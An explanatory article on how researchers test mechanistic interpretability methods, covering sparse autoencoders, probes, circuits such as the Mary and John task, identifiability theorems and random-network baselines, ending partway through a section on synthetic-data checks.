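# How researchers judge whether a mechanistic interpretability method works when theory gives no guarantee

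## What do these methods claim to find inside a neural network?

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of artificial intelligence research that examines the internal parts of a trained neural network to explain how it turns inputs into outputs. The modern field grew out of studies of image classifiers around 2020 and has since moved mostly to language models. Researchers record a network's internal activity, switch parts of it off, copy values from one run into another, and propose explanations of what each part contributes. Most of their methods have no theorem showing that what they report is really there, so much of the work is testing the methods themselves.

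Mechanistic interpretability exists because nobody writes a neural network's program by hand. A network is a long sequence of arithmetic operations whose constants, called weights, start out random. Training repeatedly runs the network on examples, measures its error, and shifts the weights slightly in the direction that reduces the error. For a language model, the error measures how badly it predicted the next piece of text. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, point out that developers design only this process and almost never understand the mechanisms it produces. Anyone with a network's file can read every weight, but the file doesn't show what any of them is for.

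### From text to activations

Most current work concerns transformers, the type of network behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. A transformer first cuts a text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and looks up a list of numbers for each one. In GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019 and that interpretability researchers still use heavily, each list has 768 numbers. Such a list is called a vector and can be pictured as an arrow in a space of 768 dimensions. A network's activations are the numbers that its internal units take while it processes an input. They change from one input to the next, unlike the network's weights.

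Each vector then passes through a stack of layers (GPT-2 small has 12), and every layer adds something to it in two stages:

x′ = x + Attn(x)

x″ = x′ + MLP(x′)

Attn stands for attention, the only stage that moves information between token positions. It consists of several attention heads that run in parallel, 12 per layer in GPT-2 small. For each position, a head assigns weights that sum to one across that position and the earlier ones. A head "attends to" a position when it gives that position a large weight. The head then takes the weighted average of the vectors at those positions, transforms it, and adds the result to the vector at the current position. The MLP, or multilayer perceptron, transforms the vector at each position separately.

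Components only add to the running total, so the final vector equals the starting vector plus one contribution from each head and each MLP. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes this additive structure as central to the field because it lets researchers split a computation into parts and study them one at a time. The split is approximate because transformers also rescale their vectors between stages. The network uses the final vector at the last position to compute a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities for the next token.

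### Features, probes and dictionaries

Researchers want to know what a network's activations stand for. A feature is a property of the input or of the computation that they think the network represents, often as a direction in activation space. For example, the activation vector might point further along one direction when the text is about cats. Researchers use the term constantly but have not settled on a definition. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) defines features as the units of representation that cannot be broken down further, whether or not a human could name them. Barez and colleagues tie a feature to a concept and require it to affect behaviour, so calling something a feature under their definition is a causal claim that has to be checked.

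Single neurons, each of which is one coordinate of the vector, are mostly a poor place to look for features because many respond to unrelated things, such as cats and cars in Bereska and Gavves's example. One explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap. A space of n dimensions has room for only n mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular ones grows exponentially with n. Overlapping features interfere with one another, but this does little harm if only a few are present at a time. Small artificial networks show superposition in experiments, for instance by representing five features with two numbers and then recovering them. Superposition is still a hypothesis for large language models, and Barez and colleagues note that neurons can respond to several concepts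 even when there are enough neurons for each concept to have its own.

One of the two common ways to look for features in the activations is to train a probe, a small classifier that predicts a property from them. Given a few thousand sentences marked "about a cat" or "not about a cat", the probe learns which direction in the activations separates the two groups. The researcher has to choose the property in advance.

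A sparse autoencoder needs no such list. It is a second network that learns to rewrite each activation vector x as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary:

x ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

Each dⱼ is a fixed direction, each zⱼ is a number that depends on the input, and m is usually several times the number of dimensions of x. For any one token nearly all the z's should be zero. A dictionary entry is called a latent, and one latent might be nonzero only on text about the colour blue. Researchers avoid calling latents features because a latent may or may not match a real one. If x̂ is the sum on the right-hand side, the standard training procedure minimises

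‖x − x̂‖² + λ(|z₁| + |z₂| + … + |zₘ|)

The squared term penalises poor reconstruction, and the term after λ penalises the use of many latents at once. With a small λ, the sum reproduces x closely but uses too many latents for anyone to read. A large λ gives a short, readable list but loses part of x, sometimes a considerable part. Sharkey and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment in which researchers replaced activations in GPT-4 with reconstructions from an autoencoder that had 16 million latents. The model then predicted text about as well as one trained with a tenth of the computing power. A bigger dictionary reduces the error, but in the limit it has one latent per data point, which explains nothing. Neither term measures whether the latents are units that the original network computes with.

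### Interventions and circuits

Other methods change the activations and measure the effect on the output. Ablation removes a component's contribution, for instance by setting one attention head's output to zero. Zero is an arbitrary choice, and later layers may depend on the head's usual output, so many researchers substitute an average or a value from another input. Activation patching copies an activation from one run of the network into another. A researcher can take an activation from "the capital of Italy is", put it into the run on "the capital of France is", and see whether the answer moves from Paris towards Rome. This identifies components that matter to the difference between the two prompts, but misses those that handle what the prompts share, such as the fact that the answer is a city.

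Steering adds a chosen vector v to the activations x, giving x + αv, where α sets the strength. Often v is the difference between average activations on two sets of prompts. For example, a vector built from requests that a chatbot refuses and requests that it accepts can push the chatbot towards refusing or complying.

A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections that researchers claim carries out a particular behaviour. For example, one small circuit continues repeated sequences, so after "A B C A B" it predicts C. One attention head passes information about each token to the next position, and a later head uses this information to find what followed the earlier B.

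### The Mary and John task

The best-known circuit in a language model concerns sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". GPT-2 small continues with "Mary", as English speakers do. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) called this task indirect object identification and built sentences for it by filling 15 templates with random names, places and objects. Across 100,000 of these sentences, the model gave the right name a higher logit than the wrong one 99.3% of the time. The right name's logit was higher by 3.56 on average; in a single sentence, a gap of that size makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John".

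Those figures compare only two names. The average probability of the right name was only 49%, and *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) puts GPT-2 small's accuracy on the task at roughly 80%. The 80% figure probably reflects a stricter count, in which "Mary" must be more likely than every other word in the vocabulary, not just "John".

The order of the names matters too. If the correct name always came first, a model could succeed by copying the first name, so test sets such as the one in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) balance "Mary and John" against "John and Mary". All of this describes the model's behaviour, not how the network arrives at "Mary".

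### Present, used, or part of an algorithm

Claims about the inside of the network come in three strengths, and the same finding can sound like any of them.

The weakest claim is that the activations contain some piece of information. Suppose a researcher trains a probe on the vector at the last word, "to", and it accurately predicts which of the two names occurred twice. This shows that the repeated name can be recovered from the vector. Barez and colleagues warn against concluding more, since a representation can hold information left over from earlier processing that no later layer uses. If the probe fails, the information may be absent, or the probe may be too simple to extract it.

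To show that the network uses the information, researchers have to change it and observe the effect. Wang and colleagues did this for a group of heads that act at the second "John" and attend either to the first "John" or to the word just after it. These heads might pass on the repeated name or the position where it first appeared. The researchers replaced the heads' outputs with outputs from sentences where that position was different. This reduced the gap between "Mary" and "John" by at least 88% as much as patching the heads that receive the signal. When they instead changed the repeated name and kept the position the same, the figure was less than 8%, so the network mainly uses the position information from these heads. A probe for the name would very likely have succeeded at the second "John" too, because the token there is the name itself, but that would not have shown what these heads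 contribute.

Showing that a network uses a feature still falls well short of identifying a mechanism. Barez and colleagues treat a successful steering experiment only as evidence of causal influence, because the added vector may alter several features at once or produce the behaviour by a route the network does not normally take.

The strongest claim is that the network runs a specific algorithm. Wang and colleagues proposed a three-step algorithm for this task: find the names in the sentence, discard any that occurs twice, and output the one that remains. They matched each step to a class of attention heads. Duplicate-token heads, part of the group just described, detect that "John" has appeared before. "S-inhibition" heads (S for subject) make later heads attend less to "John", and "name movers" copy the name they attend to into the output. The full circuit, which includes several supporting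 classes, has 26 heads and reproduces most of the model's preference for "Mary".

A claim of this kind needs more support because many algorithms produce the same answers. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) describes a transformer with one layer and two heads that perfectly solves a simplified version of the task, so the behaviour does not require a mechanism like the one in GPT-2 small. Researchers also cannot safely assume that a network uses the algorithm a person would think of first. Sharkey and colleagues describe a small transformer that learned to do modular addition using Fourier transforms, a strategy that researchers understood only in retrospect.

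Knowing the algorithm should let researchers predict how the model handles inputs that nobody used to find it. If GPT-2 small works by discarding repeated names, then repeating "Mary" as well should cause more errors. Wang and colleagues inserted sentences such as "Mary had a good day" before the final clause, and the model preferred "John" 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. Inserting an extra mention of "John" instead left the error rate at 0.4%, so the added sentence alone did not cause the errors. This is decent evidence that duplication matters, but it also shows that the three steps are incomplete. Taken literally, they discard both names and leave nothing to output, yet the model still preferred "Mary" in about three quarters of these sentences. Wang and colleagues say that they do not fully understand what happens in these cases, and that someone could have found the failure without knowing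 the circuit.

### Why a convincing picture is not enough

Interpretability papers are full of attractive figures, such as attention maps, lists of the texts that most activate a latent, and circuit diagrams with labeled nodes. Barez and colleagues complain that researchers pay more attention to whether such explanations are understandable than to whether they are faithful to the network, which rewards persuasive explanations. Sharkey and colleagues say that researchers have commonly mistaken hypotheses for conclusions, and that people can often find a plausible meaning in a list of top-scoring texts even when the direction was chosen arbitrarily.

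The Mary and John circuit shows how an accurate picture of attention can mislead. A map of a name mover head's attention at the word "to" has a thick line back to "Mary", and these heads do give the correct name 0.59 of their attention on average. But the line only shows where the head takes its input from, not what information it takes. A map can also miss information that a head passes on. The S-inhibition heads demonstrably pass on the location of the first "John", but they attend mainly to the second, so a map of their attention gives little hint of that information.

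The line on an attention map is equally weak evidence of use. GPT-2 small has two other heads that attend to names as the name movers do, so they look the same on the map, but they write the opposite into the output and make "Mary" less likely. Backup name movers take over the copying only when a researcher disables the regular ones, and no picture of the intact network shows that they will.

In this sentence, the right answer, "Mary", is both the first name and the name that occurs once. A line from "to" to "Mary" therefore fits the algorithm "copy the first name" as well as it fits "copy the name that was not repeated". To tell the two apart, researchers have to run the sentence with the names in the other order.

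## Why is there no guarantee that a method finds what is really there?

Swapping the names in one sentence can separate two candidate algorithms. A guarantee would do far more, because it would limit the error for a whole class of networks at once. It would name the class, list assumptions that a researcher can check, and give a bound. For every network N in the class that meets the assumptions, it would state that

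distance(R(N), S(N)) ≤ ε

where R(N) is the structure that the method reports, S(N) is the structure really in the network, and ε is small enough to be useful. Nobody has proved a theorem of this kind for the features or circuits of a large language model.

The lack of a guarantee is surprising, since researchers can inspect every part of a network. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, point out that researchers can also repeat any experiment perfectly and intervene anywhere, yet they study networks much as physicists study the weather. Researchers have no agreed definition of a feature, so they cannot prove how far a method's results are from the correct ones. Ayonrinde and Jaburi add that mechanistic interpretability rests on the conjecture that people can understand the algorithms that let networks generalise.

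### Identifiability

Even with a definition, the evidence has to single out one answer. Statisticians call this property identifiability. Let θ stand for the unknown quantity and P_θ for the distribution of observations that it produces. The unknown is identifiable if

P_θ = P_θ′ implies θ = θ′

so different values of θ always produce different observable distributions. If a scale shows only the combined weight of two parcels, the individual weights are not identifiable, and weighing the pair again won't help. Someone has to take a different measurement, such as the weight of one parcel alone.

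In interpretability, θ is an explanation, since researchers already have the weights. For a sparse autoencoder, the observations are activation vectors and θ is the dictionary. Take a dictionary with two entries, d₁ for "blue" and d₂ for "sky". A dictionary with the entries d₁ + d₂ and d₁ − d₂ fits every activation equally well, because

z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ = ½(z₁ + z₂)(d₁ + d₂) + ½(z₁ − z₂)(d₁ − d₂)

Researchers can tell the two dictionaries apart by their sparsity, but not by their reconstruction error. On a text about a blue car, the first dictionary needs one entry and the second needs both of its entries. Some ambiguity always remains, because a researcher can reorder the entries, or double one and halve its coefficient, without changing the sum, but this doesn't harm the interpretation.

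### When a sparse dictionary is recoverable

Mathematicians studied this problem, called sparse dictionary learning, long before anyone trained an autoencoder on a language model. They assume that each observed vector has the form

x = Dz + noise

where D is an unknown matrix with n rows and m columns, one column per dictionary entry, and z has at most k nonzero entries. The central requirement is the spark condition: if Dz = Dz′, and neither z nor z′ has more than k nonzero entries, then z = z′. Equivalently, no column in any set of 2k columns is a combination of the others.

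*When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?* (2011) proves that, without noise, a suitable set of samples determines the dictionary, except for the order and scale of its columns. Garfinkle and Hillar extended the result to noisy data in *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation* (2016). Under their conditions, if a dictionary of the right size fits every sample to within ε using at most k columns per sample, then each column of that dictionary is within a fixed multiple of ε of a true one. The conditions for this guarantee hold for almost every dictionary when the samples have at least 2k dimensions and there are enough of them.

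The number of samples that guarantees success can be enormous. The general formula is m(k − 1) × (m choose k) + m, where m is the number of true dictionary entries, k is the number active at a time, and "m choose k" counts the ways to pick k entries out of m. With 10,000 entries and ten active at a time, that is about 2.5 × 10³⁸ samples. This number is sufficient but not necessary, and in small simulations a small fraction of it made success nearly certain. The guarantee also covers fewer true entries if the researcher chooses too large a dictionary. With m′ learned entries and more than one active at a time, it covers at most 2m − m′ of the true ones, so it covers none when the learned dictionary is twice the true size.

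Knowing that a dictionary is unique doesn't provide a way to find it. *New Algorithms for Learning Incoherent and Overcomplete Dictionaries* (Arora, Ge and Moitra, 2013) gave an efficient algorithm with a recovery guarantee for dictionaries that have more entries than dimensions. The algorithm compares pairs of samples. If the dictionary's entries overlap little, two samples that share no active entry have a small inner product, so a large inner product means they share one. The algorithm uses these matches to group the samples by entry, then estimates each entry as the direction along which its group varies most.

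The proof assumes that the inner product of any two unit-length columns is at most μ/√n, for a small μ, and that at most roughly √n/(μ log n) entries are active. It also assumes that active coefficients average zero, stay away from zero and are independent of one another, and that no group of entries is active together much more often than chance would produce. For GPT-2 small, which has 768 dimensions, √n/log n is about 4. This is only a rough indication because the theorem leaves a constant unspecified, but a word in context plausibly has more than four properties that a model represents. *More Algorithms for Provable Dictionary Learning* (Arora, Bhaskara and colleagues, 2014) raised the limit to n divided by a power of log n, but its algorithm is slower and requires a further condition on the dictionary.

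Sparse autoencoders use a different procedure from these algorithms, so the guarantees do not apply to them. In *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) analysed a simplified autoencoder with no biases, no sparsity penalty and the same weights for encoding and decoding. They proved that a solution with the lowest possible reconstruction error can still misreport the features. In one example, three features are represented in two dimensions. The first feature has its own dimension, and the other two share the second dimension with opposite signs. If the true values are (0.5, 1.0, 0.8), the activation is (0.5, 1.0 − 0.8), or (0.5, 0.2). The autoencoder returns (0.5, 0.2, 0), so the second feature, which is actually the strongest, appears weaker than the first, and the third appears absent.

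Decoding the wrong values gives exactly (0.5, 0.2), a perfect reconstruction, and the wrong values are sparser than the right ones. No improvement to the autoencoder could fix this example, because both sets of values produce the same activation. Cui and colleagues also proved that this problem disappears in the limit where features are so rare that at most one is active at a time.

### Why nobody can check the conditions on a language model

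To check these conditions on a language model, a researcher would need to know D, k and m, which the method is supposed to discover. Measuring the overlap between learned entries doesn't show that the conditions hold, since training could produce entries with little overlap even if the model's real features overlap heavily. A result by Garfinkle and Hillar partly avoids this problem. If the learned dictionary and its coefficients meet the conditions themselves, any other dictionary of the same size that fits as well, and as sparsely, must be nearly the same. But testing the spark condition is NP-hard, which means a fast algorithm for it would yield fast algorithms for every problem whose solutions are quick to check. Whether this is possible is the open question known as P versus NP, and most computer scientists expect that it isn't.

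Even a successful check would depend on the equation x = Dz + noise, which rests on the hypothesis that activations are sums of feature directions. Sharkey and colleagues distinguish a weak form of this hypothesis, that networks represent some features this way, from a strong form, that they represent all features this way. Results from probes and steering support the weak form, but experiments have shown that the strong form is false for some networks. Some features may need several dimensions, for instance if a network arranges the months of the year in a circle. But *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) notes that a circle can also arise when a network compresses correlated one-dimensional features, so the shape alone doesn't show which explanation is right.

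Researchers can test one part of the equation, the leftover error, and current autoencoders do badly on this test. Sharkey and colleagues cite work in which a linear function of the original activation predicted much of the error's size and direction. Plain noise would not be predictable in this way, so the dictionaries are evidently missing some structure, although this result doesn't show what it is.

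### Circuits that are too hard to find

Sometimes a correct answer exists but takes too much computation to find. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) studied multilayer perceptrons and treated a circuit as a subset of neurons. Their basic problem is to find a circuit of at most u neurons that, on its own, gives the same output as the whole network for one given input. They proved that this problem is NP-complete, so a proposed circuit can be checked quickly, but no known algorithm finds one quickly in every case. If the circuit has to match the network on every possible input, the problem falls into a class that computer scientists believe is even harder.

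Finding a nearly optimal circuit is also hard in general. Unless P equals NP, no efficient algorithm can always find a circuit within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest one, or within a fixed percentage of its size. The same limits apply to finding a small set of neurons whose ablation changes the output, and to finding a small set to patch. If a related conjecture holds, these problems remain hard even in shallow networks.

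These are worst-case results, meaning that any efficient algorithm must fail on some networks, but perhaps not on the ones people train. Adolfi and colleagues consider this possible, though they think the evidence so far points the other way. They also found that some useful questions can be answered efficiently. One example is finding a circuit that reproduces the output and contains at least one neuron whose removal would change it. An algorithm can do this by deleting neurons one at a time until the output changes, then restoring the last one deleted. The resulting circuit may still contain many neurons that contribute nothing.

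Adolfi and colleagues argue that a well-known automated method, which deletes components one by one when removing them has little effect, is suited to finding circuits of this looser kind. That would help explain why published circuits sometimes include superfluous parts or fail on new inputs. Researchers can also translate the single-input problems into logic puzzles for existing solvers, which often work well in practice on problems that are hard in the worst case.

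### What the impossibility theorems rule out

Other theorems concern feature attribution, an older branch of interpretability. Here a "feature" is an input variable, such as a pixel or a loan applicant's income, and an attribution method scores how much each feature contributed to an output. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) studied methods that are both complete and linear. A complete method gives scores that add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output on some baseline inputs. If a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each variable, a linear method scores each variable using only that variable's function. SHAP and Integrated Gradients, two of the most common methods, have both properties.

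Suppose a user wants to know whether a slight increase in one variable will raise or lower the output. For any rule that answers from the scores alone, the theorem states that

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Sensitivity is the probability that the rule detects a fall, and specificity is the probability that it correctly reports a rise. Each is calculated for the model on which the rule does worst. By these measures, the rule does no better than a coin toss.

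The problem appears even with one variable, a baseline of 0 and an input of 1. Completeness requires the variable's score to equal f(1) − f(0). Suppose one model is f(x) = x, and another rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1.5 at x = 0.5, then falls steadily, passing through 1 at x = 1. The score is 1 for both models, but increasing the input slightly from 1 raises the first model's output and lowers the second's.

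The theorem applies when some baseline inputs lie outside the neighbourhood of interest and the class of models is flexible enough to contain such pairs. Neural networks of reasonable size meet the second condition. The theorem doesn't rule out success on a particular model, and the scores are correct for linear models. But when Bilodeau and colleagues tested SHAP and Integrated Gradients on networks trained with eight standard datasets, both methods performed close to random guessing in almost every case.

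The theorem covers only attribution methods that are complete and linear. The gradient, which is the slope of the output at the input itself, is not covered, and it reliably shows whether the output responds to small enough changes. For larger changes, a user can query the model many times. In one example with ten variables and a limit on how steeply the output can change, about 20,000 queries are enough to detect a dependence with over 90% sensitivity and no false alarms. The theorem doesn't cover probes, sparse autoencoders or activation patching either, but Bilodeau and colleagues' advice to define the question precisely and then look for a method that answers it directly still applies to them.

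*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves a limit on ranking input variables by importance, using the proof checker Lean. When two variables are strongly correlated, equally good models can disagree about which matters more. No ranking can then be faithful to each model, stay the same across all of them and put every pair of variables in order. This matters less to someone studying a single fixed network, because they don't need the ranking to hold for other networks.

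### Working without a theorem

Without guarantees, researchers work in a loop, which Sharkey and colleagues describe as splitting a network into parts, proposing what each part does and testing the proposal. If the proposal fails, researchers revise it or the split. From 2023 to 2025, they revised a tool itself, the sparse autoencoder, in much the same way.

Researchers turned to sparse autoencoders because of superposition. Older techniques such as principal component analysis cannot find more directions than the activation space has dimensions. In 2023 researchers reported that sparse autoencoders could, and that many of the resulting latents seemed interpretable. In May 2024 Anthropic amplified a latent for the Golden Gate Bridge in its model Claude, which then kept mentioning the bridge. Sparse autoencoders dominated the field for most of the following year. Making Gemma Scope, Google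 DeepMind's public collection of them, took more than a fifth of the computing power OpenAI used to train GPT-3.

Users soon found that the penalty on coefficient size pushed every coefficient towards zero, so the autoencoders understated how strongly features were present. One new design separated the decision about whether a latent is active from the estimate of its size, and another dropped the penalty and kept only the k largest coefficients. Other faults were more fundamental. Autoencoders trained on general text mostly lacked a good latent for refusing harmful requests, while those trained on chat transcripts had one, which is evidence against the idea that the method finds a network's basic units. A latent for words beginning with "e" might also fail to activate on "elephant" because a separate elephant latent had absorbed that case.

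By spring 2025 Anthropic had largely moved on to transcoders, which approximate what a component computes instead of reconstructing its activations. In December 2025, a group led by Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind argued that attempts to reverse-engineer whole networks had produced too little and that the field should pursue more practical goals.

Christopher Potts, a Stanford linguist who helped develop a rival family of causal methods, objected in August 2024 that the field was converging on one method too early, without a record of successes to justify neglecting the alternatives. Potts later argued that the mathematical case for the method was also weak, because different dictionaries can achieve perfect reconstruction at the same level of sparsity. The bridge demonstration did not compare the method with simply prompting the model to talk about the bridge. Potts considered the field's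 later move away from the method no more rational than its early enthusiasm, since researchers gave little weight to most negative results until influential insiders began to criticise the method.

Defenders of the approach can reply that scientists often have working instruments before they have a theory of them. Sharkey and colleagues hold that progress is possible without firm foundations, and that even confused concepts can be useful. The history of dictionary learning supports this view. In the 1990s researchers trained sparse dictionaries on photographs of natural scenes and found patterns like those that cells in the visual cortex respond to. Researchers developed efficient algorithms with guarantees for large dictionaries of overlapping entries much later, and Arora and colleagues' 2013 analysis helped to explain why one of the popular heuristics works.

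Researchers who learned dictionaries from photographs could compare them with recordings from the brain, and different algorithms applied to different photographs gave similar patterns. Early makers of thermometers had no theory of heat, but they could test their instruments in melting ice and boiling water. Potts complained that the field had committed itself to sparse autoencoders before it had many checks of this kind.

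## Does the method also find structure where there is none?

One check is to run a method on something that cannot contain what the method looks for. In 2009 neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) recount in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that the standard analysis of the time found places in the salmon's brain that seemed to predict the emotional situations. The analysis tested many small regions separately without correcting for the number of tests. If each test has a one in a thousand chance of a false alarm, 50,000 tests will produce about 50 false alarms.

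The salmon was a null baseline, a case where the structure researchers are looking for should be absent. For a neural network, the usual null baseline is a copy with random weights. The copy has the same layers and processes the same inputs, but it has learned nothing.

### Early randomisation tests

In 2018 Julius Adebayo and colleagues ran this check on saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that seem to matter most to an image classifier's answer. When they replaced the classifier's weights with random ones, it could no longer classify anything, but some methods still produced maps that someone judging by eye would have accepted as explanations. Adebayo and colleagues compared these methods to edge detectors, which outline the objects in a picture without any training or classifier.

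Probes need a further control because they are trained and may learn the task on their own. In 2019 John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed control tasks, which give each word a random label that stays the same wherever the word appears, so a probe can succeed only by memorising the labels. They defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. A probe that scores 95% on parts of speech and 90% on random labels has a selectivity of only 5 points, so most of its success could come from memorisation. In their experiments on the language model ELMo, probes on the first layer were slightly more accurate on parts of speech than probes on the second, but much less selective.

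Random weights can be a hard baseline to beat, because untrained networks transform their inputs in useful ways. *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers* (Zhong and Andreas, 2024) cites an early image-recognition experiment in which combining the outputs of an untrained one-layer network worked about as well as using fully trained networks. A probe on a random network may therefore score well above chance.

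### Measuring the effect of training

Suppose a probe reads one layer of a trained network and predicts whether a film review is positive or negative. The probe is right 71% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, so the network seems to contribute 21 points. A researcher then makes 99 copies of the network with random weights and trains a new probe on each. These probes average 64% accuracy, and none reaches 71%.

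Méloux and colleagues give a standard formula for the p-value, the probability of a result at least this good if training made no difference:

p = (1 + number of random copies that match or beat the trained network) / (1 + number of random copies)

Here p = (1 + 0) / (1 + 99) = 0.01. The result is statistically significant, but training added only 7 points. The method also gets the other 14 from random networks, presumably because "awful" and "wonderful" produce different activations whatever the weights are.

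Testing several layers makes a false positive more likely, as in the salmon study. With 12 layers, a simple correction divides the usual threshold of 0.05 by 12, giving about 0.004, so p = 0.01 is no longer low enough. The researcher would need at least 239 random copies, all scoring below the trained network, to reach the new threshold.

Méloux and colleagues ran tests of this kind on BERT, an older language model from Google, using 20 random copies. Probes for the sentiment of film reviews beat guessing by a wide margin at every layer, but they did not significantly outperform probes on the random copies at any layer. The test is weak because with 20 copies the lowest possible p is 1/21, or about 0.048, so a single copy that matches BERT by chance pushes a layer's p above the 5% threshold. BERT's advantage over the copies grew in the later layers, so training may well have added something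 there.

Probes for parts of speech still passed the test in BERT's middle layers, although the effects were much smaller than they had looked against a baseline of always guessing the most common label. In another experiment, probes predicted the coordinates of named places from the activations of Pythia-160m, a small model. The random versions kept the model's trained embeddings (the vectors it looks up for each token), which already held some geographical information. Probes on the trained model's final layers still did clearly better than probes on the random versions.

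### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied the check to sparse autoencoders, in a paper that they revised in 2026. They used the Pythia family of open language models, in sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. For each model they trained autoencoders at several layers, with 64 times as many latents as dimensions and 32 latents active at a time. They then repeated the procedure on four altered versions of the model:

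- the untrained weights that Pythia's developers had saved before training began
- random weights throughout, drawn so that each weight matrix kept the mean and variance of the trained one
- random weights of the same kind, but with the trained embeddings left in place
- a control with trained weights, in which every occurrence of a token got a fresh random vector, so that "cat" never looked the same twice

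To score an autoencoder, they sampled 100 latents, had a language model describe each one, and measured how well each description identified the tokens where the latent was active. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random networks overlapped, while the control stayed near chance. The random networks did relatively worse in the smallest model. On reconstruction measures, too, the random networks were generally closer to the trained network than to the control. On several measures, networks with rescaled random weights resembled the trained network more than the one with the saved initial weights did. A researcher who used only the initial weights would therefore have had an easier baseline to beat.

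The results held when Heap and colleagues trained some of the autoencoders on ten times as much text, and when they varied the dictionary size. They also trained deliberately poor autoencoders on the one-billion-parameter model, with only twice as many latents as dimensions and four latents active at a time. These reconstructed the activations much less accurately, but the descriptions of their latents scored about as well as those for the full-sized autoencoders. The description score therefore did not distinguish poor autoencoders from better ones, or random networks from trained ones.

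Heap and colleagues did find a difference when they measured how many different tokens each latent responded to. For a given latent, let q(t) be the share of its total activation that falls on token t in the texts that activate it most. The entropy of this distribution is

H = −Σ q(t) log q(t)

A latent's entropy is zero if it responds to one token and log 8 if it responds equally to eight. In trained networks the average entropy rose in later layers, as expected if those layers represent more abstract properties. In random networks it was generally lower, and latents did not become more complex with depth. For example, one latent from layer 12 of an untrained network was active on the word "trainers" in texts about tennis coaching, medical simulators and running shoes.

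High entropy alone does not indicate abstraction, since the control also had high entropy. Its latents were active on scattered tokens that no description captured. Only the trained network had latents that were active on many tokens and also matched their descriptions. Averaging over all latents hides this group, because latents for single words are easy to describe.

### Structure that comes from the input

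A positive result on a random network need not be an error. Text has structure before any network processes it, and a random network can pass this structure on. Suppose the input vectors are sparse sums of features, x = Dz + noise, as in dictionary learning. If a layer multiplies x by a random matrix W, the result is

Wx = (WD)z + W × noise

The same few entries of z are active, and only their directions have changed. An autoencoder that finds them has found something real.

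Heap and colleagues' control supports this explanation. When tokens no longer had consistent vectors, the description scores fell to near chance, so the method does not produce good descriptions from just any input. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) reports related evidence from Pythia-70m, whose token vectors are independent random draws before training. The activations of both the trained and the untrained model showed regularities in how tokens are distributed in the text, and training did not make the activations more predictable.

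Random networks may also add structure. Heap and colleagues passed artificial data through a small random network with a nonlinear step, then trained autoencoders on the outputs. The autoencoders could reconstruct the outputs fairly sparsely even when the inputs were Gaussian noise. Word vectors also became easier to reconstruct sparsely after passing through such a network. They leave open whether preserved or added structure matters more in random transformers.

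"This latent is active on 'trainers'" can thus be true of a random network, but it doesn't show that the network learned a concept or computes with it. The choice of baseline depends on the claim. Someone who claims only that activations reveal the current token should compare against the control with inconsistent vectors, because random networks do reveal the token. Claiming that training created a representation requires a comparison against random weights.

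The paper drew quick replies on the forum LessWrong, in the discussion *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update*. One commenter attributed the similar scores to the evaluation methods and offered to bet that latents from random networks are much lower in quality. Another argued that single-token latents explain the scores, and noted that all the random-network examples in the paper's appendix were single-token latents. Heap and colleagues' entropy results mostly support this second explanation.

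Commenters also pointed out that Anthropic had tried random weights in 2023, on a one-layer model. Anthropic's researchers found many latents for single tokens, such as "span" and "file", and others they could not interpret, which were active in seemingly arbitrary sets of contexts. They concluded that training creates richer structure than the distribution of tokens alone. In that small model, both human readings of the latents and automatic scores showed a difference between trained and random weights. Heap and colleagues added evidence that the scores stop showing this difference in larger models.

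The conclusion may also be specific to language. Heap and colleagues cite a 2024 chess experiment in which autoencoders extracted considerably more meaningful structure from trained transformers than from random ones. They suggest that single words are rare and meaningful, so a sparse method will find them even in a random transformer. Useful chess concepts, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once, don't necessarily appear as sparse patterns in the input.

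### Autoencoders on artificial data

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) first tested autoencoders on artificial data whose features they knew. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and built each data point by adding about 20 of them with random strengths. They gave every autoencoder the correct settings, 3,200 latents with a target of 20 active at a time, though nobody knows the correct numbers for a real model.

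They measured reconstruction by explained variance:

explained variance = 1 − (mean squared error) / (mean squared distance from the average data point)

A value of 1 means perfect reconstruction, and 0 means no better than always predicting the average. A feature counted as recovered if some latent's direction had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular.

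When all features were equally common, three of the four designs (BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka) explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. BatchTopK found 3 out of 3,200. The fourth, TopK, found 99.9% of the features. TopK allows exactly 20 active latents for each data point, while BatchTopK allows an average of 20 per data point across a batch. Korznikov and colleagues think the stricter rule leaves less room for alternative solutions.

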